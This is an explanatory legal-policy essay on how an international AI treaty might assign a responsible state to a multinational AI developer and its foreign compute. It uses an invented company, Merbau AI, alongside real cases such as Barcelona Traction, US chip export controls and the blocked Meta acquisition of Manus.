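# Which state answers for a multinational AI developer and its foreign compute

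## One developer, several states: the problem and the law it rests on

Companies that build advanced AI often work across several countries. A developer can be incorporated in one state, train its models on machines in another, rent those machines from a company based in a third, and sell the results almost anywhere. But treaties bind states, so an international agreement that limits AI training or provides for its inspection has to work through governments. Its drafters must therefore decide which government answers for which developer. The *responsible state* is the state that must answer under a treaty for what a given developer or computing site does.

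Merbau AI is an invented company incorporated in Singapore. Its *ultimate parent*, the company in its corporate group that no other company controls, has its headquarters in China. Merbau trains its models in a Malaysian data centre run by an American cloud company, the *operator*. The operator leases the building from a Malaysian property firm and owns the chips inside, which a different American company designed. Merbau's researchers work in London, and most of its customers are in the European Union.

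| Layer | In the invented case | State attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Merbau AI | Singapore by incorporation, China through the ultimate parent |
| Operator | The cloud company running the data centre | United States |
| Building | A property firm owns it | Malaysia |
| Chips | The operator owns them; another US firm designed them | United States by ownership and design, Malaysia by location |
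| Staff | Researchers in London | United Kingdom |
| Model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) | Training produces them in Malaysia | Malaysia, then any state where Merbau stores a copy |
| Users | Customers of the finished model | EU member states |

Merbau's *home state*, the state whose nationality the company has, could be either Singapore or China. Malaysia is the *host state*, where the activity takes place. The EU countries are *market states*. The United States is a *supplier state* because it controls exports of the chips, and it is also the operator's home state.

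### What training involves

How much each layer matters depends partly on the technology. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. Training, in which the system adjusts its weights as it processes vast amounts of data, is the part of development that uses the most computing. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs. A large run often takes thousands of specialised chips working as a single cluster, which developers usually keep in one big data centre because communication between distant chips is inefficient. The cluster draws a great deal of power, which makes a large run fairly easy to detect and ties it to a place.

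Deployment means running the finished model for users. Many copies can run at once. They don't have to run where the model was trained, because the weights are a file, which is much easier to move than a data center.

Merbau never possesses the chips it trains on. It rents them from an operator, and its engineers use them over a network, which is called *remote access*. The industry term for this kind of rental is infrastructure as a service. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists the biggest sellers as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, followed by Alibaba and Tencent. It also found that US companies operate nearly half, by investment value, of the data-centre projects in its sample outside the United States, so an American operator in Malaysia is not unusual.

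### No claimant, or too many

Suppose a treaty requires each member state to stop developers from training above an agreed number of FLOP until an inspector has approved the safety plan. Merbau starts a training run above that threshold. Malaysian officials say that Merbau is a Singapore company, and Singaporean officials say that no computing takes place in Singapore. Chinese officials say that Merbau and its parent are separate companies, and US officials say that the American firm only rents out machines. None of these replies is absurd, and the run continues. The inspector needs Malaysian permission to enter the building, company records from Singapore and interviews in London, but doesn't know which government to contact first.

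Several governments may instead claim authority over Merbau at once and give incompatible orders. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, describes a 1996 US law passed to penalise non-American firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated. Other governments protested and passed blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with a foreign measure. A firm subject to both laws could obey only one. Merbau's operator would face the same conflict if an American order required it to hand over training logs and a Malaysian statute forbade it to do so.

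### Making rules and enforcing them

International law's rules on jurisdiction separate the *power to prescribe*, the authority to make rules for people's conduct, from the *power to enforce*, the authority to compel obedience. Lawyers add a power to adjudicate, which concerns the courts. A state can prescribe rules for conduct abroad, but it can normally enforce them only within its own borders.

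The leading case is *Lotus*, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927 by its president's casting vote. The *Lotus*, a French ship, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, Turkish nationals had died, and a Turkish court had set out to try a French national for it. On enforcement, the judges held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. They left states much wider discretion to prescribe law.

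Later practice has tightened the looser half, which Kamminga reads as requiring a sufficient connection between the state and whatever it wants to regulate. Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, broadly agrees, finding that states now have to point to a recognised ground. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, considers the theory unsettled but reaches much the same result in practice.

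In Merbau's case, Singapore's parliament can forbid Singapore companies from training above the threshold anywhere in the world, including Malaysia, but Singapore's police cannot enter the Malaysian data centre and switch off the machines.

### The grounds for a claim

A *jurisdictional hook* is a fact that gives a state a legal basis to regulate something. Four main kinds apply to an AI developer.

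Territory is the least contested basis for jurisdiction. A state has jurisdiction over persons, property and activities inside its borders, so Malaysia has jurisdiction over the data centre and everything that happens there. But a single act can take place in more than one state. Ryngaert notes that in criminal law a state can usually claim jurisdiction if one constituent element of the offence took place on its territory. If a researcher in London types the command that starts the run in Malaysia, the UK can also argue that it has territorial jurisdiction.

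Nationality lets a state regulate its nationals wherever they are, including, according to Kamminga, companies, ships and aircraft. Singapore can regulate Merbau on this basis, and the United States can regulate the operator. China may be able to regulate Merbau too, because states variously claim companies based on where they are incorporated, where they have their seat or, for some purposes, who controls them.

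Under the third ground, effects, a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. American courts have applied this idea to foreign cartels since 1945, and the EU has also adopted it. The EU is not a state, but Oxman explains that the same principles govern the powers its members have transferred to it. But economic activity and online content have effects nearly everywhere. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to take steps to prevent sales of Nazi merchandise through its auction service, although the servers were in the United States and the service was aimed mainly at users there. By similar reasoning, any country where people use Merbau's model could try to regulate its training.

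The last basis is the protective principle, which covers foreign acts that threaten a state's essential interests, such as counterfeiting its currency or plotting a coup. A government that feared that Merbau's model could be used to attack its networks might invoke the principle even if it had no other link to the company. Nobody disputes that the principle exists, but Kamminga calls the conditions for using it ill-defined.

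Two further grounds for jurisdiction, the nationality of a victim and the gravity of certain international crimes, matter less here. None of the grounds covers the design of a chip as such. Unlike a ship, a chip has no nationality in law, so a supplier state has to act through its exporters or stretch one of the grounds to fit.

According to a survey in the United Nations' *Yearbook of the International Law Commission* for 2006, a state's claim to jurisdiction abroad usually coincides with another state's, most often that of the state where the conduct took place. For data centres, Richardson and colleagues list the host state, the operator's home state and the users' state as possible simultaneous claimants. The law does not rank these claims. Ryngaert writes that no rule gives priority to the state with the greatest interest. Many lawyers would put the territorial state first, but that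 does not settle the question for online activity, because the places of the server, upload and viewing are all territorial links.

American lawyers tried to fill the gap in 1987 with a "rule of reason", under which courts and regulators weigh every state's interests before applying their own law. Ryngaert doubts that anyone can apply it objectively, since judges tend to favour their own state. He suggests instead that the state with the strongest link should act first, and that a state with a weaker link should step in only if the better-placed one fails to act and the failure harms the global interest. Some national prosecutors already handle war crimes cases this way, though Ryngaert does not think international law requires it yet.

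### Permission is not a duty

Almost all of this law is permissive. It allows Singapore to regulate Merbau but does not require it to, which leaves gaps. In 2004 the US Supreme Court rejected claims by foreign buyers who had overpaid for vitamins under a worldwide price-fixing cartel, because their losses abroad were separate from any harm in America. Ryngaert writes that the buyers could not turn to their own courts either, so they could not recover their money anywhere.

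Treaties can turn the permission into an obligation. The Convention against Torture requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to prosecute or extradite them. Senegal did neither with Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, and the International Court of Justice held that it had broken the convention by failing to prosecute. Such a duty comes from a treaty, and general international law places no equivalent duty on states for a developer like Merbau.

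### Who may regulate, who is able to, who must answer

Arguments about AI and jurisdiction often conflate these three questions, even though their answers can be different states. The grounds above determine only which states *may* regulate Merbau, and nearly every state in the table qualifies.

A state's ability to act depends on which people and property it can reach. As Richardson and colleagues stress, a claim of jurisdiction does not by itself bring control. Control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. Malaysia can seal the building or cut the power. Singapore can freeze Merbau's bank accounts and prosecute any director who lives there. The United States can order the operator's managers on its own soil to close Merbau's account, which the operator can do remotely, so no American official has to enter Malaysia. The EU can block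 sales, though by then the training is over.

The limits are less clear for digital inspection. Ryngaert thought it was not fully settled whether the ban on enforcement abroad also covers remote searches of foreign computers. Belgian law let an investigating judge order the copying of data held abroad so long as the other state was informed, which he thought was in tension with *Lotus*. The other state's consent removes the difficulty. Under a 1998 agreement between Britain and the Netherlands, a Scottish court sat in the Netherlands to try two Libyans for the Lockerbie bombing. States could use an AI treaty to give inspectors the same kind of consent in advance.

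Which state must answer if things go wrong is a separate question. By default, a state answers for the conduct of its government organs and of those acting under their direction, instigation or control. It does not answer for a company's conduct merely because the company is its national. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, explained in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility that the law takes this approach because private persons act on their own account and a state should answer for what it does as an organisation. China would therefore answer for Merbau's training run itself if officials in Beijing directed it, but not merely because Merbau has a private parent company in China.

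A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. After gunmen killed members of an international boundary commission in Greece in 1923, a panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. The International Court of Justice applied a similar standard, known as *due diligence*, in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. States have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and they breach it if they fail to take all the measures within their power, not merely because harm occurs. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the court extended this standard to what states do about private emitters under the Paris Agreement. The opinion concerned greenhouse gases, and deriving a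 general duty over AI training from it would take further argument.

States can agree on a stricter standard. The court repeated in the same opinion that the general rules of responsibility give way where a treaty clearly sets special ones, so an AI treaty could make one named state answer for Merbau even if that state had been diligent. If the drafters keep the due diligence standard, the choice of state matters a lot, because a duty to do what is "within its power" requires less of a state with little power over the company. If Singapore were the responsible state, it could fine Merbau, write to Malaysia for help, get no reply, and reasonably argue that it had done its duty even though the chips were still running.

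## How a company gets a nationality: incorporation, headquarters or control

In the last example, the task of writing to Malaysia fell to Singapore only because Merbau is on Singapore's company register. A different government would have had that task if the drafters had chosen the place where Merbau's directors meet, or the nationality of its owners, as the test. International law has no company law of its own, so it takes the idea of corporate nationality from national legal systems, which use different tests.

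### The competing tests

The simplest test is the place of incorporation, the state under whose law the founders created the company. A register entry normally proves it. This test is also the easiest to manipulate, because founders can register a company in a country they have never visited, and the company may need little more there than an address and an annual fee.

Several continental European countries have traditionally preferred to determine a company's nationality by its seat of management, the place from which the directors actually run it, so a mailbox address is not enough. But directors can fly to a meeting, or join by video and have the minutes record whichever city they choose. A firm whose executives live on three continents may not have a seat in any useful sense.

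Other rules depend on who owns or controls the company. Governments have applied such rules most readily in wartime. In 1916 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a tyre company registered in England. Germans held all but one of its shares, and most of the judges accepted that such a company could have enemy character.

A person or company can control a business without owning most of its shares. Suppose a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53 per cent, and so controls the company. Contracts can give control without any shares. In many Chinese internet groups, foreign investors buy shares in an offshore company that has contractual power over a Chinese business. Because Chinese individuals own that business, its shareholdings don't show its link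 to the offshore company.

A fourth approach assigns a company the nationality of the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A group then cannot hide its nationality by operating through a foreign subsidiary, although it can still change the result by putting a new holding company above the old parent or moving the head office.

### Why Belgium could not sue over Barcelona Traction

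The leading case on the choice between a company's state and its owners' state is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911, and its subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia. Belgium said Belgians owned most of its shares. The company stopped paying interest on its bonds in 1936 because of the Spanish Civil War, and it never resumed payments on the sterling bonds because the Spanish authorities later refused it the foreign currency. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish business later went to a new Spanish company. Canada protested to Spain for some years and then gave up, and Belgium sued.

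Belgium relied on diplomatic protection, the procedure by which a state takes up a claim for a national whom another state has injured. It had to show that Spain had violated the rights of Belgians. The judges held that it could not, because a limited company is legally separate from its shareholders and Spain's measures were taken against the company. The shareholders had lost money, but a loss does not by itself mean that a legal right was breached. Shareholders had some rights of their own, such as voting at general meetings and receiving declared dividends, but Belgium had not based its case on those.

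That left the company's own rights, which only the company's state could defend. The court applied the traditional rule that a company's state is the one where it is incorporated and has its registered office. Belgium's case would have been stronger if the law required a genuine connection between company and state, as the court had required for an individual's citizenship in 1955. The judges declined to adopt a general test like that for companies, but added that Barcelona Traction's connection with Canada was real anyway, because it had kept its office, accounts and share register there for decades.

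The judges considered two situations in which the shareholders' state might bring a claim on their behalf. The first was that the company had ceased to exist, but Barcelona Traction, though ruined, still existed in law. The second was that the company's own state could not act for it, but Canada could and had stopped doing so. The judges rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one.

The reasoning was partly practical, since shares in a large company change hands constantly and their owners live in many countries. If every owner's state could bring a claim, a government that settled with one state might face a claim from another the next year. A treaty that assigned AI developers by share ownership would have a similar problem, because share trading could change a developer's home state during a training run.

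The court ruled the same way in 2007, when Guinea tried to claim on behalf of two Congolese companies that belonged to a Guinean businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo. It held that Guinea could defend his personal rights and his rights as a shareholder, but not the companies' rights.

These cases are weaker authority for an AI treaty than they may seem, because they concern which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf. That state is free to do nothing, as Canada was. A state responsible for an AI developer would need to have a duty, and nothing in *Barcelona Traction* implies that the state of incorporation is the best one to bear it.

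### When control displaces incorporation

The International Law Commission revisited the question in its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection. Article 9 keeps incorporation as the rule and then provides an exception for companies with almost no connection to the state that registered them. Another state takes over as the state of nationality if three conditions hold together:

1. Nationals of another state or states control the company.
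2. The company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation.
3. Its seat of management and its financial control are both in another state, and in the same one.

If any condition fails, the company keeps the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The third condition is the hardest to meet. A company with directors in one foreign country and financial controllers in another keeps its original nationality, even if it does no business where it is registered. The Commission wanted a single answer, and this wording avoids a choice between the directors' state and the financiers' state. It also makes it easy for a company to avoid the exception by keeping management and financial control in different countries.

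The articles have not become a treaty, and they set no numerical threshold for "control" or "substantial business activities". However, under Article 9 a company that loses the nationality of one state gains that of another, and an AI treaty would need to ensure this too.

### Ukrainians who sued Ukraine as Lithuanians

Some investment treaties determine a company's nationality by incorporation, with no exception. These treaties let a company from one member state take another to arbitration over harm to its investments. Tokios Tokelės, a Lithuanian publishing and printing company with a subsidiary in Ukraine, was 99 per cent owned by Ukrainian nationals, who also made up two thirds of its management. It accused the Ukrainian authorities of harassing the subsidiary for publishing a book favourable to the opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko.

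Ukraine objected that this was a dispute between Ukrainians and their own government. In 2004 the tribunal voted two to one to let the case proceed. The treaty between Lithuania and Ukraine defined a Lithuanian investor as any entity established in Lithuania under its laws, and the majority saw no reason to add a condition that the two governments had left out. The tribunal's president, Prosper Weil, dissented, arguing that the arbitration system existed for international investment and that this was Ukrainian capital invested in Ukraine. The company lost on the merits in 2007, but the ruling on nationality has been influential.

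The majority also pointed out that states already had a way to exclude such companies. A *denial of benefits* clause lets a state refuse a treaty's protection to a company that outsiders own or control and that has no substantial business in the state where it is registered. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which predates the case, contains such a clause, but it covers only owners from a third state, and the owners of Tokios Tokelės came from the state the company was suing. The US model investment treaty of 2004 and the later Trans-Pacific trade agreement also cover companies that nationals of the denying state own or control. Even a clause like that might not have excluded Tokios Tokelės, which seems to have run a real business in Lithuania.

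Tribunals have also differed on when a state can invoke such a clause. In 2005 a tribunal hearing a claim by the company Plama against Bulgaria held that the Energy Charter clause takes effect only once the state invokes it, and only for the future. Another tribunal, applying a different treaty, let Bolivia invoke its clause after the claim had begun. Under the Plama reading, a government must find out who owns a company before it has a particular reason to check.

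The device would also transfer badly to AI because it relies on companies wanting the nationality they stand to lose. Investors want to belong to a treaty state because it brings them protection. A developer trying to avoid a training limit would gain from a finding that it was not really a Singapore company, unless the treaty also named the state that must answer for it instead.

### The headquarters test in US chip controls

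One US rule classifies companies by headquarters rather than place of incorporation, though it was written to restrict exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) in October 2023, effective 17 November. It introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced AI chips to any entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a country in Group D:5. The group consists of states under a US arms embargo, including China, which for this purpose covers Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

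The licence requirement applies to chips delivered anywhere outside the United States. If Merbau ordered chips for its own building in Malaysia, the seller would need a licence because Merbau's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives nearly the same example, listing Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as places where a buyer's local address does not remove the requirement.

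In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, and moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new obligations, and some exporters wondered whether the older headquarters requirement had gone too. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which the bureau issued on 31 May 2026, said the requirement still applied because it predated the scheme. Operators of genuine data centres could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". The bureau has since repealed the scheme and extended the headquarters formula to companies that rent computing remotely, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

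Neither the May 2026 guidance nor the bureau's earlier answers to exporters define "headquartered". Those answers, in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), refer to a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S.", so a company is not headquartered in a country just because it has an office there.

In *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade body, asked the bureau to choose how to determine where a company is headquartered, either by a simple test, such as place of incorporation, or by one that weighs several connections. It also asked whether exporters could rely on a customer's website, how often they had to check again, and what "control" meant if it was used to identify the ultimate parent. The two tests would give opposite results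 for some of the most important buyers. Several of China's largest internet groups have their offices in China but a parent company incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so their parents would fall outside the rule if headquarters meant place of incorporation.

One part of the AI Diffusion Rule did use ownership to identify the top of a corporate group. A licence exception let each recipient receive a limited amount of chip computing power a year. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), the exception treated the recipient as the parent with "ultimate ownership" of the goods. This was presumably meant to stop a group from collecting a separate allowance for each subsidiary. The association complained that the definition conflicted with the one elsewhere in the export regulations.

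In practice, lawyers have filled the gap. Crowell & Moring, a US law firm, advises exporters to trace a customer's ultimate beneficial owners to find headquarters in the listed countries. This is sensible caution, but identifying a company's owners does not by itself establish where its parent has its head office.

### Counting to 50 per cent

The bureau wrote a more precise rule for companies it had already named on its Entity List, which identifies foreign organisations that need licences for specified American goods. Until 2025 these restrictions generally did not cover a listed company's subsidiary unless it was listed too. The affiliates rule of 30 September 2025 automatically extended them to any entity at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities (summarised in Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

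Kharon, a firm that sells data for sanctions checks, gives an example. Two listed companies own 35 per cent and 15 per cent of a third company, which falls under the rule because their stakes add up to 50 per cent. The third company owns half of a fourth, which also falls under the rule. The listed companies indirectly own only a quarter of the fourth company, but it is still covered because the rule applies separately at each level of ownership.

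The rule is based on ownership, regardless of control. It extends from a listed owner to its subsidiaries, but not from a listed subsidiary to its parent. A listed owner could try to avoid the rule by selling shares until it holds 49 per cent. The bureau partly anticipated this by treating a large minority stake as a warning sign. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer must establish the percentage or, if it cannot, get a licence.

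As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is not in force, while the headquarters test applies. The bureau suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed days before that year ended, prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Kharon reports that the US Treasury secretary had linked the extension to efforts towards a broader deal with Beijing. A government can drop a test from its regulations in a deal with the state the test was aimed at, which is a reason for other governments not to build a treaty on it.

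### One company under every test

A more complicated corporate group shows how far the tests diverge. Suppose Merbau's board meets in London, near its researchers. Its ultimate parent is registered in Seychelles, has its head office in Beijing and is wholly owned by Chinese founders. The parent owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati investors own the other 40 per cent. The holding company owns 60 per cent of Merbau, and the same Emirati investors own the remaining 40 per cent directly. Every share carries one vote.

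The Chinese founders' economic share of Merbau is 36 per cent (60 per cent of 60 per cent). The Emirati investors have the other 64 per cent, with 40 per cent held directly and 24 per cent (40 per cent of 60 per cent) held through the holding company. But the Chinese parent controls Merbau, because it outvotes the Emiratis in the holding company, which in turn outvotes them in Merbau.

| Test | Deciding fact | Merbau's home state |
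|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Entry in the Singapore register | Singapore |
| Seat of management | Board meetings in London | United Kingdom |
| Majority of economic ownership | Emirati investors' 64 per cent | United Arab Emirates |
| Control through votes | Parent's majority at each level | China |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters, if that means head office | Offices in Beijing | China |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters, if that means incorporation | Entry in the Seychelles register | Seychelles |

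Under Article 9, Merbau keeps Singapore's nationality. Foreigners control the company, and it may well have no substantial business in Singapore, but its management and financial control are in different countries. Its management is in London, while its parent makes the financial decisions in Beijing. If the board moved to Beijing, all the conditions would be met and China would become Merbau's state of nationality.

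If the affiliates rule were in force and the parent were on the Entity List, the rule would cover Merbau, because each company in the chain owns at least 50 per cent of the next. If the parent then sold 11 per cent of the holding company to the Emirati investors but kept a contractual right to appoint most of its directors, its stake would fall to 49 per cent. The rule would no longer cover the holding company or Merbau, even though the same people in Beijing would still choose Merbau's management. The Beijing company might still be the "ultimate parent" under the chip controls, depending on whether that term refers to majority ownership or control. The industry asked a similar question in 2024.

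### Certainty against control

The main argument for using incorporation is that it settles a company's nationality quickly. An inspector who learns of a training run can identify the home state the same day, and the governments concerned will get the same result from the same document. The state of incorporation also has some power over the company, which it can fine or, as a last resort, dissolve. Exporters have asked for a test that is easy to check, and the Semiconductor Industry Association wanted any definition of headquarters to rest on public information that a company could find with reasonable effort.

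A control test is better at identifying who can stop the run. In the example above, the parent could replace Merbau's directors, and Chinese officials could press the parent to act. Officials in Singapore may be able to reach only a company secretary. If incorporation were the only test, developers would also have a reason to register in the state with the weakest supervision, which might have no staff able to assess a safety plan.

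But control often depends on private contracts, and the people who know the terms have reason to hide them. The United States can use a vague test because exporters have to investigate, and one who is unsure can apply for a licence and wait. When two governments each say the developer belongs to the other, there is no exporter to resolve the doubt. The American test is also meant to catch companies, so it can join its criteria with "or". A company based in Singapore with a parent based in Beijing meets the second criterion, which is enough for a licensing officer. A treaty that used the same words to choose a responsible state could select both Singapore and China.

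Incorporation therefore looks like the better default, with control as a reason to move responsibility to another state. Article 9 roughly follows this approach, but its third condition is too easy to avoid for this purpose, since Merbau avoids it by holding board meetings in London. Drafters could drop the requirement about where the board meets and let control alone move responsibility. They would then have to define control and require the developer to disclose its ownership and voting agreements before training.

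## When companies, founders and staff move

The ownership papers that Merbau files before a training run describe the company on one day. Its owners could reorganise the group a month later and so change the company's home state under the tests of corporate nationality.

### How a developer changes its home state

Founders who want to move a developer abroad often start by registering a new holding company in the country they have chosen. Shareholders then exchange their shares in the old company for shares in the new one, and the old company becomes a subsidiary. Some countries, including Singapore, also let a foreign company transfer its registration there and remain the same legal person.

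The old company then sells or licenses its intellectual property, mainly code, model weights and training data, to the new one. None of the nationality tests depends on who owns these assets, but the transfer can change which company counts as the developer. Once the new company holds the weights and rents the computing, there may be little left to regulate at the old one.

People usually move too. The seat of management moves with the directors, and the head office moves with the senior managers. Moving the researchers changes neither, although it brings them within reach of the new state's police and courts. The owners may also sell to a foreign buyer, which changes who controls the company even if nobody moves.

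| Step | Nationality tests it can change | What it leaves as before |
|---|---|---|
| New holding company abroad | Ultimate parent's headquarters, if that means incorporation | The developer's own registration, managers and final owners |
| Transfer of intellectual property | None directly, but a company of another nationality may become the developer | What the staff know |
| Relocation of managers and staff | Seat of management; headquarters, if that means head office | Registration, owners and the staff's citizenship |
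| Sale to a foreign buyer | Ownership, control and ultimate parent | Registration and often the offices |

A company can incorporate in one country while keeping its technology and staff in another. An investor writing in Asia Times describes a pitch from the founder of a semiconductor business that was incorporated in Singapore but had its intellectual property, product and team in China.

### Manus leaves China

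Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, went much further. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The company was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post report.

The product came out in March 2025, and two months later the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore, which took it outside US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. A source told Axios, for *China may crack down on "Singapore-washed" tech companies* (2026), that Benchmark had invested on the understanding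 that the company's employees in China, about 100 people, would move south, and that they quickly did. Presumably some moved and others lost their jobs.

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. By then Manus was registered and headquartered in Singapore, and its new parent was headquartered in California. None of the tests in the previous section would have made China its home state after the sale, though a control test might have before it, when the Chinese founders still ran Manus as an independent company.

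China intervened anyway. In January 2026 its Ministry of Commerce said it would check whether the purchase complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. Officials reportedly stopped two of the co-founders from leaving China during the investigation (Semafor; AFP via SpaceWar). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw, in a one-line statement that did not name Meta (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

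Reversing the purchase was awkward because Meta had already paid and absorbed the staff (Quartz, 2026). Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete some of the data they had generated since the sale. The founders were back in charge by September, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described the ownership as unresolved and reported talk that the Chinese internet group Tencent might become the largest shareholder. If that happened, an ownership test might treat Manus as partly Chinese again, even if its address stayed in Singapore.

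### The ground for China's claim

The commission acted through the office that runs China's security review of foreign investment. The rules for that review, in force since 2021, cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, including the purchase of Chinese businesses. Under the rules, officials can order the parties to undo a deal, and a buyer with less than half the shares has control if it can materially influence the target's staffing, finances or technology.

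Meta had bought a Singapore company, so the rules could apply only if Manus was still in some sense a Chinese business. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, gives the fullest explanation of how it could be. Zhou writes that Chinese regulators give more weight to the substance of a transaction than to the holding company's address. Manus had developed its core technology largely in China, its founders and engineers came from there, and its data had Chinese connections. On this view, Manus was still a Chinese business after it moved to Singapore. This is Zhou's inference, because the commission gave no reasons in its one-line statement.

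The commerce ministry's January statement suggests a more conventional argument. If Manus took restricted technology out of China in 2025 without a licence, China could penalise it for an act committed on Chinese territory, wherever the company went next. This would depend on what Manus exported and whether it needed a licence. The investment argument is wider because it would apply even if every export had been lawful.

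China could enforce the order without sending anyone to Singapore. Two founders were in China and could not leave. Chinese advertisers also pay Meta billions of dollars a year, even though its social networks are banned in China, and Semafor suggested that Meta might not want to risk that revenue. Axios raised the possibility that employees' relatives in China could face consequences.

Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Manus told users only that it had to meet "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". Neither company seems to have publicly challenged China's order to reverse the purchase after April.

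Singapore said little about the deal. In February the deputy prime minister, Gan, told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* (2026) that the competition authority was not reviewing the sale, because the parties had not notified it and nothing suggested a threat to competition. Gan added that selling is a common outcome for start-ups and their investors. In July another minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China's intervention had not broken Singapore's laws and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States (Caixin, *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal*, 2026). Chee did not go as far as accepting that China had authority over Manus. But a treaty making Singapore responsible for Manus would have relied on a government that chose not to contest another state's decision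 about who could own the company.

### China's October 2026 proposal

Chinese officials then began writing rules that would apply earlier, when technology leaves the country. In July 2026, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarised reports that the commerce ministry was asking leading AI companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring top start-ups. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports.

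China bars exports of prohibited technology and requires a licence for exports of restricted technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists some of the AI entries in a draft of the controls. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work. It would restrict design technology for some advanced AI chips. According to a commerce ministry spokesperson, it would also prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

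The spokesperson also distinguished using a model from exporting it, in a transcript on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The distinction depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A foreign customer who sends questions to a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets one program call another) receives answers but not the model. The draft does not restrict this access or lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Installing the model on servers abroad counts as an export.

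Suppose Merbau's Chinese parent has trained a restricted model in Beijing. It could serve customers in Paris from Beijing without a licence, but would need one to copy the weights to the American operator's data centre in Malaysia. Copying them to its own cloud abroad would also be an export, but could qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as close to immediate. Automatic licences would also cover open-source releases and Chinese companies' self-run computing centres overseas. The controls would not apply to technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

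The draft is not in force. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gave 15 November as the end of public consultation, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December 2026. But one requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, and this also applies to transfers that were already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, had registered their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

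Registration is also compulsory when a foreign person or company becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China. The ministry would therefore learn of a deal like Meta's even if no file crossed the border, provided the technology still counted as Chinese. The ministry's answers do not explain when technology stops being domestic after its developers leave. Registration notifies officials but is not itself a licence.

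### Jurisdiction over the people

Nationality jurisdiction covers people as well as companies, so a researcher who moves abroad with the company stays subject to the laws of their country of nationality. China could prosecute a Chinese engineer from the London team if they return, or seize their property in China.

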